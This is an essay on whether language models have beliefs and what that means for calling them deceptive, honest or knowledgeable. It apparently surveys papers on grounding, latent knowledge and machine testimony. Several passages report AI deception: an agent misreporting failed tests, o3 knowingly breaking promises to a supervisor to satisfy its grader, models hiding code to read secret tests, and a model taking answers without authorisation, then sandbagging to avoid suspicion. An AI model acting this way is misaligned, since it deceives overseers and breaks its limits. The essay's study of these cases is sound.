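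What a body adds to a language model depends on how the two are connected. In SayCan, a robot system from 2022, a language model rated how useful each possible action would be, a separate module used the robot's sensors to estimate whether the action was feasible, and the system multiplied the two numbers. If fetching a sponge had a usefulness of 0.6 and a feasibility of 0.1, it scored 0.06, and the robot would instead fetch a towel with a usefulness of 0.3 and a feasibility of 0.9, which scored 0.27. The language model took no account of whether there was a sponge in the room. This criticism applies much less to newer systems such as Gemini Robotics, but they still get most of their language from text rather than from growing up among people who speak it.

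Ishita's missing condition is "ontic grounding", which requires a system's errors to have consequences for its survival or its goals. A bacterium that mistakes poison for food may die, whereas a language model's error leads at most to an adjustment of its weights. A robot that misjudges the distance to a cup and drops it seems to meet this condition, as does a programming agent whose code fails its tests, if we allow that these systems have goals. Ishita accepts that the condition isn't limited to living things. But meeting it can't be enough for knowledge, because a robot vacuum cleaner that misjudges where its charging dock is will run out of power, and hardly anyone thinks it knows more than a chatbot does.

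The table lists what each critic thinks is missing and what might supply it. The last column doesn't include a larger network, so scale alone wouldn't satisfy any of the critics.

| Critic | What is missing | Sense of "architecture" | What might supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searle | The causal powers of a brain | The whole system, including what it is made of | A machine with those powers, which Searle doesn't identify |
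| Shanahan | A way to check words against a shared world | The whole system | Tools, cameras and bodies, by degrees |
| Goddu and colleagues | Ends of its own, and an idea of causes that comes from acting | The whole system and its training | Training on the results of its own actions, for causes; no known remedy for ends |
| Haugeland and Smith | Caring about how things are | The whole system | Unknown; Smith doubts that better calculation would do it |
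| Roli and colleagues | A need to keep itself in existence | The whole system | A machine that produces and maintains its own parts |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Intentions behind its words | Network design and training | Internal states that are about things and explain the output |
| Sambrotta | Being answerable for what it says | The whole system, especially its social standing | People who hold it responsible, and an ability to appreciate sanctions |
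| Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching* | A link between each claim and its evidence | Training | Search, if the answer really depends on the source |
| Helton | The ability to give up a belief when the evidence changes | Training and memory | Learning that continues after release |
| Sarma | Lines it never trades away, and a check that halts it | Training | A separate check built into the system |
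| Ishita | Errors that have consequences for the system itself | The whole system | A body, or goals that its mistakes can frustrate |

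## What changes in practice if AI systems have no beliefs?

Suppose a programming agent reports to a user that all tests passed when two failed. She believes it and releases the program. Most people would say that the agent deceived her, but it is unclear whether something without beliefs can deceive anyone.

The usual definitions of deception mention the deceiver's beliefs. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) adapts a definition from psychology, under which a model deceives if it deliberately tries to create or maintain a belief that it considers false. Lying is narrower and means stating something one believes to be false. Philosophers disagree about the details. According to *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), critics of the old definition "to cause to believe what is false" object that it includes accidents, and many of them require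 an intention. Thomas Carson thinks that someone can deceive without believing the claim to be false. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) advises researchers to be careful with the word "deception" unless they can show that the system privately kept an accurate representation of the facts. An agent that misreported its test results because it had misread them would have made a mistake, even though the user would end up with the same false belief as if the agent had deceived them.

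### Four ways to say that the model deceived the user

| Way of speaking | "The model deceived the user" means |
|---|---|
| Literal belief | The model believed that two tests had failed, and said that all had passed so that she would think so. |
| Useful fiction | The model behaved as if it believed that two tests had failed and wanted her to think otherwise. |
| Generalized attitudes | One internal state represented the failures, another worked as a goal of getting the work accepted, and together they produced the false report. |
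| No belief | The report gave her a false belief, and reports like it tend to get the model's work accepted. |

If a model literally has beliefs, we can use them to predict what it will do in situations nobody has tried. For example, a model that believed two tests had failed and wanted to hide this should leave the failures out of its summary, and change its story if the user started reading the logs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays. If it keeps whining at an owner who is obviously sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining gets the door opened. A poker player who bluffs would stop if she thought her opponent had seen her cards. But anyone who says that a model literally believes something has to defend a theory of belief and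 show that the model satisfies it. If no model does, no AI system has ever deceived anyone under the usual definitions of deception.

Treating an AI system's beliefs as a useful fiction gives the same predictions as assuming they are real. Smolin and Wilder were able to predict capable models' answers from one estimated degree of belief, which gives this approach some support. If the fiction works, an interpretationist such as Daniel Dennett would say the system really does have beliefs. Anyone who disagrees with him has no explanation of why the fiction works, and so can't say when it will stop working.

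Several versions of the fiction may also fit the facts. Smith and colleagues point out that we can often infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because we know roughly what it wants, but we are unsure of both a model's beliefs and its goals. The agent's false report would fit a model that wanted approval and had registered the failures, or one that wanted to be brief and had classed the two tests as irrelevant. In one of their experiments, they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. When they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, the effect disappeared. They conclude that the original instruction probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, so a researcher who called its answers lies would have been wrong.

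David Chalmers (2025) proposes a weaker technical notion, "generalized propositional attitudes", which don't require a mind. Even a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that to explain an AI system we need to find its attitudes to whole propositions, not only the concepts active inside it. A system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". We also need to know which attitude is involved, because it matters greatly whether a system represents a war as something that has happened or as something to bring about.

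Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", in which one system reads another's computations and lists its attitudes as they change. The programming agent's log might contain a judgement, with a credence of 0.95, that two tests had failed, followed by the goal that the user accept the work. Researchers could then predict that altering the judgement would change the agent's report, and they could use the log to warn the user before she read the report. But nobody can yet produce such a log. Chalmers notes that researchers using standard probes have to specify in advance which propositions to look for, and that it isn't obvious how to extend the probes from belief-like states to goals. Some of the attitudes we attribute to a system may also have no matching internal state. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays a certain kind of attack without any internal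 state that represents it, because each attack emerges separately from the program's search.

Deception can also be defined without reference to a system's beliefs. *AI Deception* (2025) counts a system as deceptive if its signals lead someone to form false beliefs and act in ways that benefit the system, whatever its mental states. This definition is enough for counting false reports, comparing models and warning users, but it groups together behavior with quite different causes. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. It will trade and conceal the trade a quarter of the time. Someone who looked only at those cases would call the program deceitful, though it concealed the trades by chance, not because of how concealing them would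 affect anyone.

Researchers can check whether carelessness explains an agent's false reports by comparing how often its errors go in each direction. The coin-tossing program would report trades it hadn't made as often as it denied trades it had made. Likewise, a merely careless programming agent should report passes as failures about as often as it reports failures as passes. If nearly all its errors are in its own favour, carelessness is a poor explanation. Shkolnikov adds that researchers should look at the scores the network gives to possible answers, because random selection can produce a false word even when the true one scored higher. These checks don't need a theory of belief, but they can't show whether a false report comes from a habit left over from training or a plan to mislead this particular user. To find that out, researchers need something like the test with the sceptical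 dog owner.

### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Some research is hard to describe without the word "belief". *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to seek high scores from its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that seeks high scores behaves just like one that aims to do what the developers want, so the researchers tried to change what the model took the grader to reward.

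Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders insisted on honesty. In the other's, these preferences were reversed. The researchers gave the two parties opposite preferences because, in earlier trials, models that learned one party's preferences had generalized them to other parties.

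Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete a programming task only by breaking the promise. The researchers tested early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing the task | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
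|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In one transcript, which the researchers picked for its clarity, the late version wrote "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor" and went ahead. They found a similar pattern in a task that tempted the model to falsify a report. They also ran the experiment with harmless matters of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, and measured the effect as

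Δ = logit R(grader wants f, other party doesn't) − logit R(other party wants f, grader doesn't),

where R is how often the model uses style f and logit means the logarithm of the odds. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, this gap grew during training whenever the grader was one of the two parties, and changed little when it wasn't. On the same scale, the gap for broken promises is about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one.

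A researcher who avoids the word "belief" can report that one set of documents led to many more broken promises than the other. But both sets discussed honesty and finishing the task, and they differed mainly in who wanted each. A natural explanation for the large effect is that something in the late version represented the grader's preference and that the model tended to satisfy it. This explanation needs only generalized attitudes, so the experiment doesn't show that o3 literally believed anything.

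The method depends on the documents having changed the right state. Smith and colleagues warn that researchers can't assume they have implanted a belief, and must test for it as they would for any other. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their models sometimes recalled the invented facts when asked but didn't use them in a task. They checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It usually identified the right party, but a model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The evidence about o3 also comes from a single training run.

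### Can training guarantee honest answers?

If a model represents things that its developers can't check, they would like it to report them honestly. In 2021, Paul Christiano and colleagues called this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, where "latent" means hidden from the people asking. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the problem a mathematical form. They call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is what the system considers most likely. An honest answer y to a question about Y satisfies

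P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = y′ | o) for every alternative y′,

where P is the probability according to the system's own model of the world and o is what it observes. A football referee who wrongly thinks his linesmen have taken bribes may ignore their correct signal and disallow a good goal. His decision is honest but not truthful.

Suppose developers train a model to say whether code is correct, using the verdicts of a human engineer who is always right during training. The model could learn to say whether the code is correct, or to say what the engineer would think. Both policies earn full reward until the code contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that if training doesn't favour one capable system over another, and the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside training, training may produce a dishonest system that imitates the evaluator.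 If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every system that earns the highest possible reward will be dishonest.

The paper's title is stronger than its theorem, which shows only that feedback on behaviour can't *guarantee* honesty under these conditions. The proof also assumes that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, that the system isn't mistaken about what it observes, and that capable systems act optimally however the situation changes, which is an idealisation. Real training may favour some systems over others that score equally well, although nobody has shown that it favours honest ones. The theorem doesn't rule out methods that examine the model's internals, such as probes.

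Friedl and colleagues represent a system's beliefs as a model of causes and effects, without taking a position on whether it has a mind. A critic who rejects even this notion of belief will say that the code-checking model can be neither honest nor dishonest. But its developers would still want correct answers about bugs they can't find, and their feedback would still reward answers that merely satisfy the engineer.

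### Do chatbots tell us things?

Someone who asks a chatbot when the last train leaves and gets a correct answer may have learned this from its testimony, as she would from a station guard, or from its output, as she would learn the time from a clock. Philosophers who follow Thomas Reid think that we may believe what people tell us unless we have a reason to doubt it. Hardly anyone would extend this to an unfamiliar gauge, which we should trust only if we have some evidence that it works. So if chatbots can't testify, users need evidence that they are reliable about train times before believing them.

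Richard Moran argues that telling someone something means assuring her that it is true, which only someone who can take responsibility for a claim can do. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton accepts that a chatbot doesn't commit itself to its claims in this way, but thinks it still takes part in linguistic practice. People draw conclusions from its answers, challenge them and get corrections. Leighton adds that if someone absent-mindedly scribbles "It's raining" on a note, without meaning to communicate anything, a passer-by can still reasonably treat it as information about the weather. That is right, but it supports the comparison with instruments, because the passer-by learns about the rain without anyone telling her.

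A better argument for machine testimony comes from Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist who teaches evolution accurately because it is her job. If her pupils gain knowledge of evolution from what she tells them, a speaker can pass on knowledge of a claim without believing it. However, the teacher has many other beliefs, including some about what the textbook contains, and she can answer for her lessons, so her case doesn't show that something with no beliefs at all could testify.

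In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) proposes judging a model's outputs as assertions without crediting it with beliefs. For example, a chatbot without access to a clock said it was 3:47 p.m. in Tokyo. We can call that claim unjustified whether or not the chatbot believed it. DeVilling compares such answers to what Harry Frankfurt called bullshit. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care what is true. DeVilling attributes this indifference to training on human ratings, but the paper's evidence comes from old models.

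DeVilling makes a more useful point about confidence. Suppose a model is 70% confident of each of 50 answers and gets 35 of them right. Its confidence is calibrated, but if it states every answer flatly, the user can't tell that she should check them. A fuel gauge that displayed a rough estimate to the nearest millilitre would mislead its user in the same way, so the criticism applies whether chatbots are speakers or instruments. Until someone shows that a chatbot can vouch for what it says, it is safer to treat it as an instrument that produces sentences. Users can ask it how sure it is, but they need evidence that that answer is reliable too.

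### Does the word "knows" mislead people?

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that we can prejudge whether a chatbot is an agent just by using ordinary verbs. The sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" presents ChatGPT as a speaker, and readers may then expect it to have other things speakers have, such as intentions. Freire and colleagues call our tendency to find minds in fluent text "linguistic pareidolia" and compare it to seeing faces in clouds.

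Cappelen and Dever think current models differ from ELIZA because they still seem to have minds after long conversations. Freire and colleagues answer that better performance might only strengthen the illusion.

Avoiding these words has drawbacks too. Smith and colleagues describe a programmer who explains Gemini's confusion by saying that it *thinks* she is using one software tool when she is using another. From this explanation she can work out what to add to her prompt, which she couldn't do from a description of token probabilities. Chalmers suggests that "model", "goal" and "probability" carry fewer unwanted associations than "belief" and "desire", and in technical writing they often serve the same purpose.

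Whether the word "knows" misleads people depends on what it leads them to expect. If a clinic tells a patient that its chatbot knows about her allergy, she may not mention it in a new conversation, where the chatbot has no record of it. She would be just as likely to make this mistake if the clinic said that the chatbot "stores information about" her allergy. The clinic should tell her that the chatbot can use only what she has written in the current conversation.

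### Safety, consciousness and moral status

A system can do harm without believing anything. Shkolnikov observes that even old poker-playing computers harmed gamblers. Højmark and colleagues describe two more recent cases. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had hidden code in its submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests. The model's detected rate of cheating was the highest METR had recorded for any public model. Anthropic reported that a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers to a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Someone who denies that these models know anything still has to explain this behaviour and prevent it from recurring.

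The claim that AI systems know nothing is about their structure and is meant to hold however well they perform, so it doesn't show that they are incapable. If the critics are right, the attack on HAWK came from a system that knew nothing about cryptography, but the designers still had to withdraw HAWK.

A system's lack of knowledge also doesn't settle whether it is conscious. A newborn baby may know hardly anything and still feel pain. Freire and colleagues distinguish agency, which includes planning and communicating, from experience, which includes pain and pleasure, and note that attributing agency to a system doesn't imply that it has experiences or welfare. Lacking agency doesn't imply lacking experience either. Whether models can connect their claims to evidence, which some critics say knowledge requires, has no bearing on whether they can suffer. A critic who says that models know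 nothing because they have no mental states does imply that they aren't conscious, but has assumed that they have no mind without showing it. Chalmers thinks that logging a system's conscious states would be harder than logging its thoughts, because there is a gap between facts about computation and facts about experience.

Many philosophers think the capacity to suffer is enough for moral status. If they are right, a conscious system could matter morally even if it knew nothing. Others give weight to desires that can be satisfied or frustrated, and they would have to decide whether a model's goals count as desires. Goals in Chalmers's generalized sense can't be enough by themselves, because a thermostat has such a goal when it keeps a room at 70 degrees, and nobody has a moral duty to help it.
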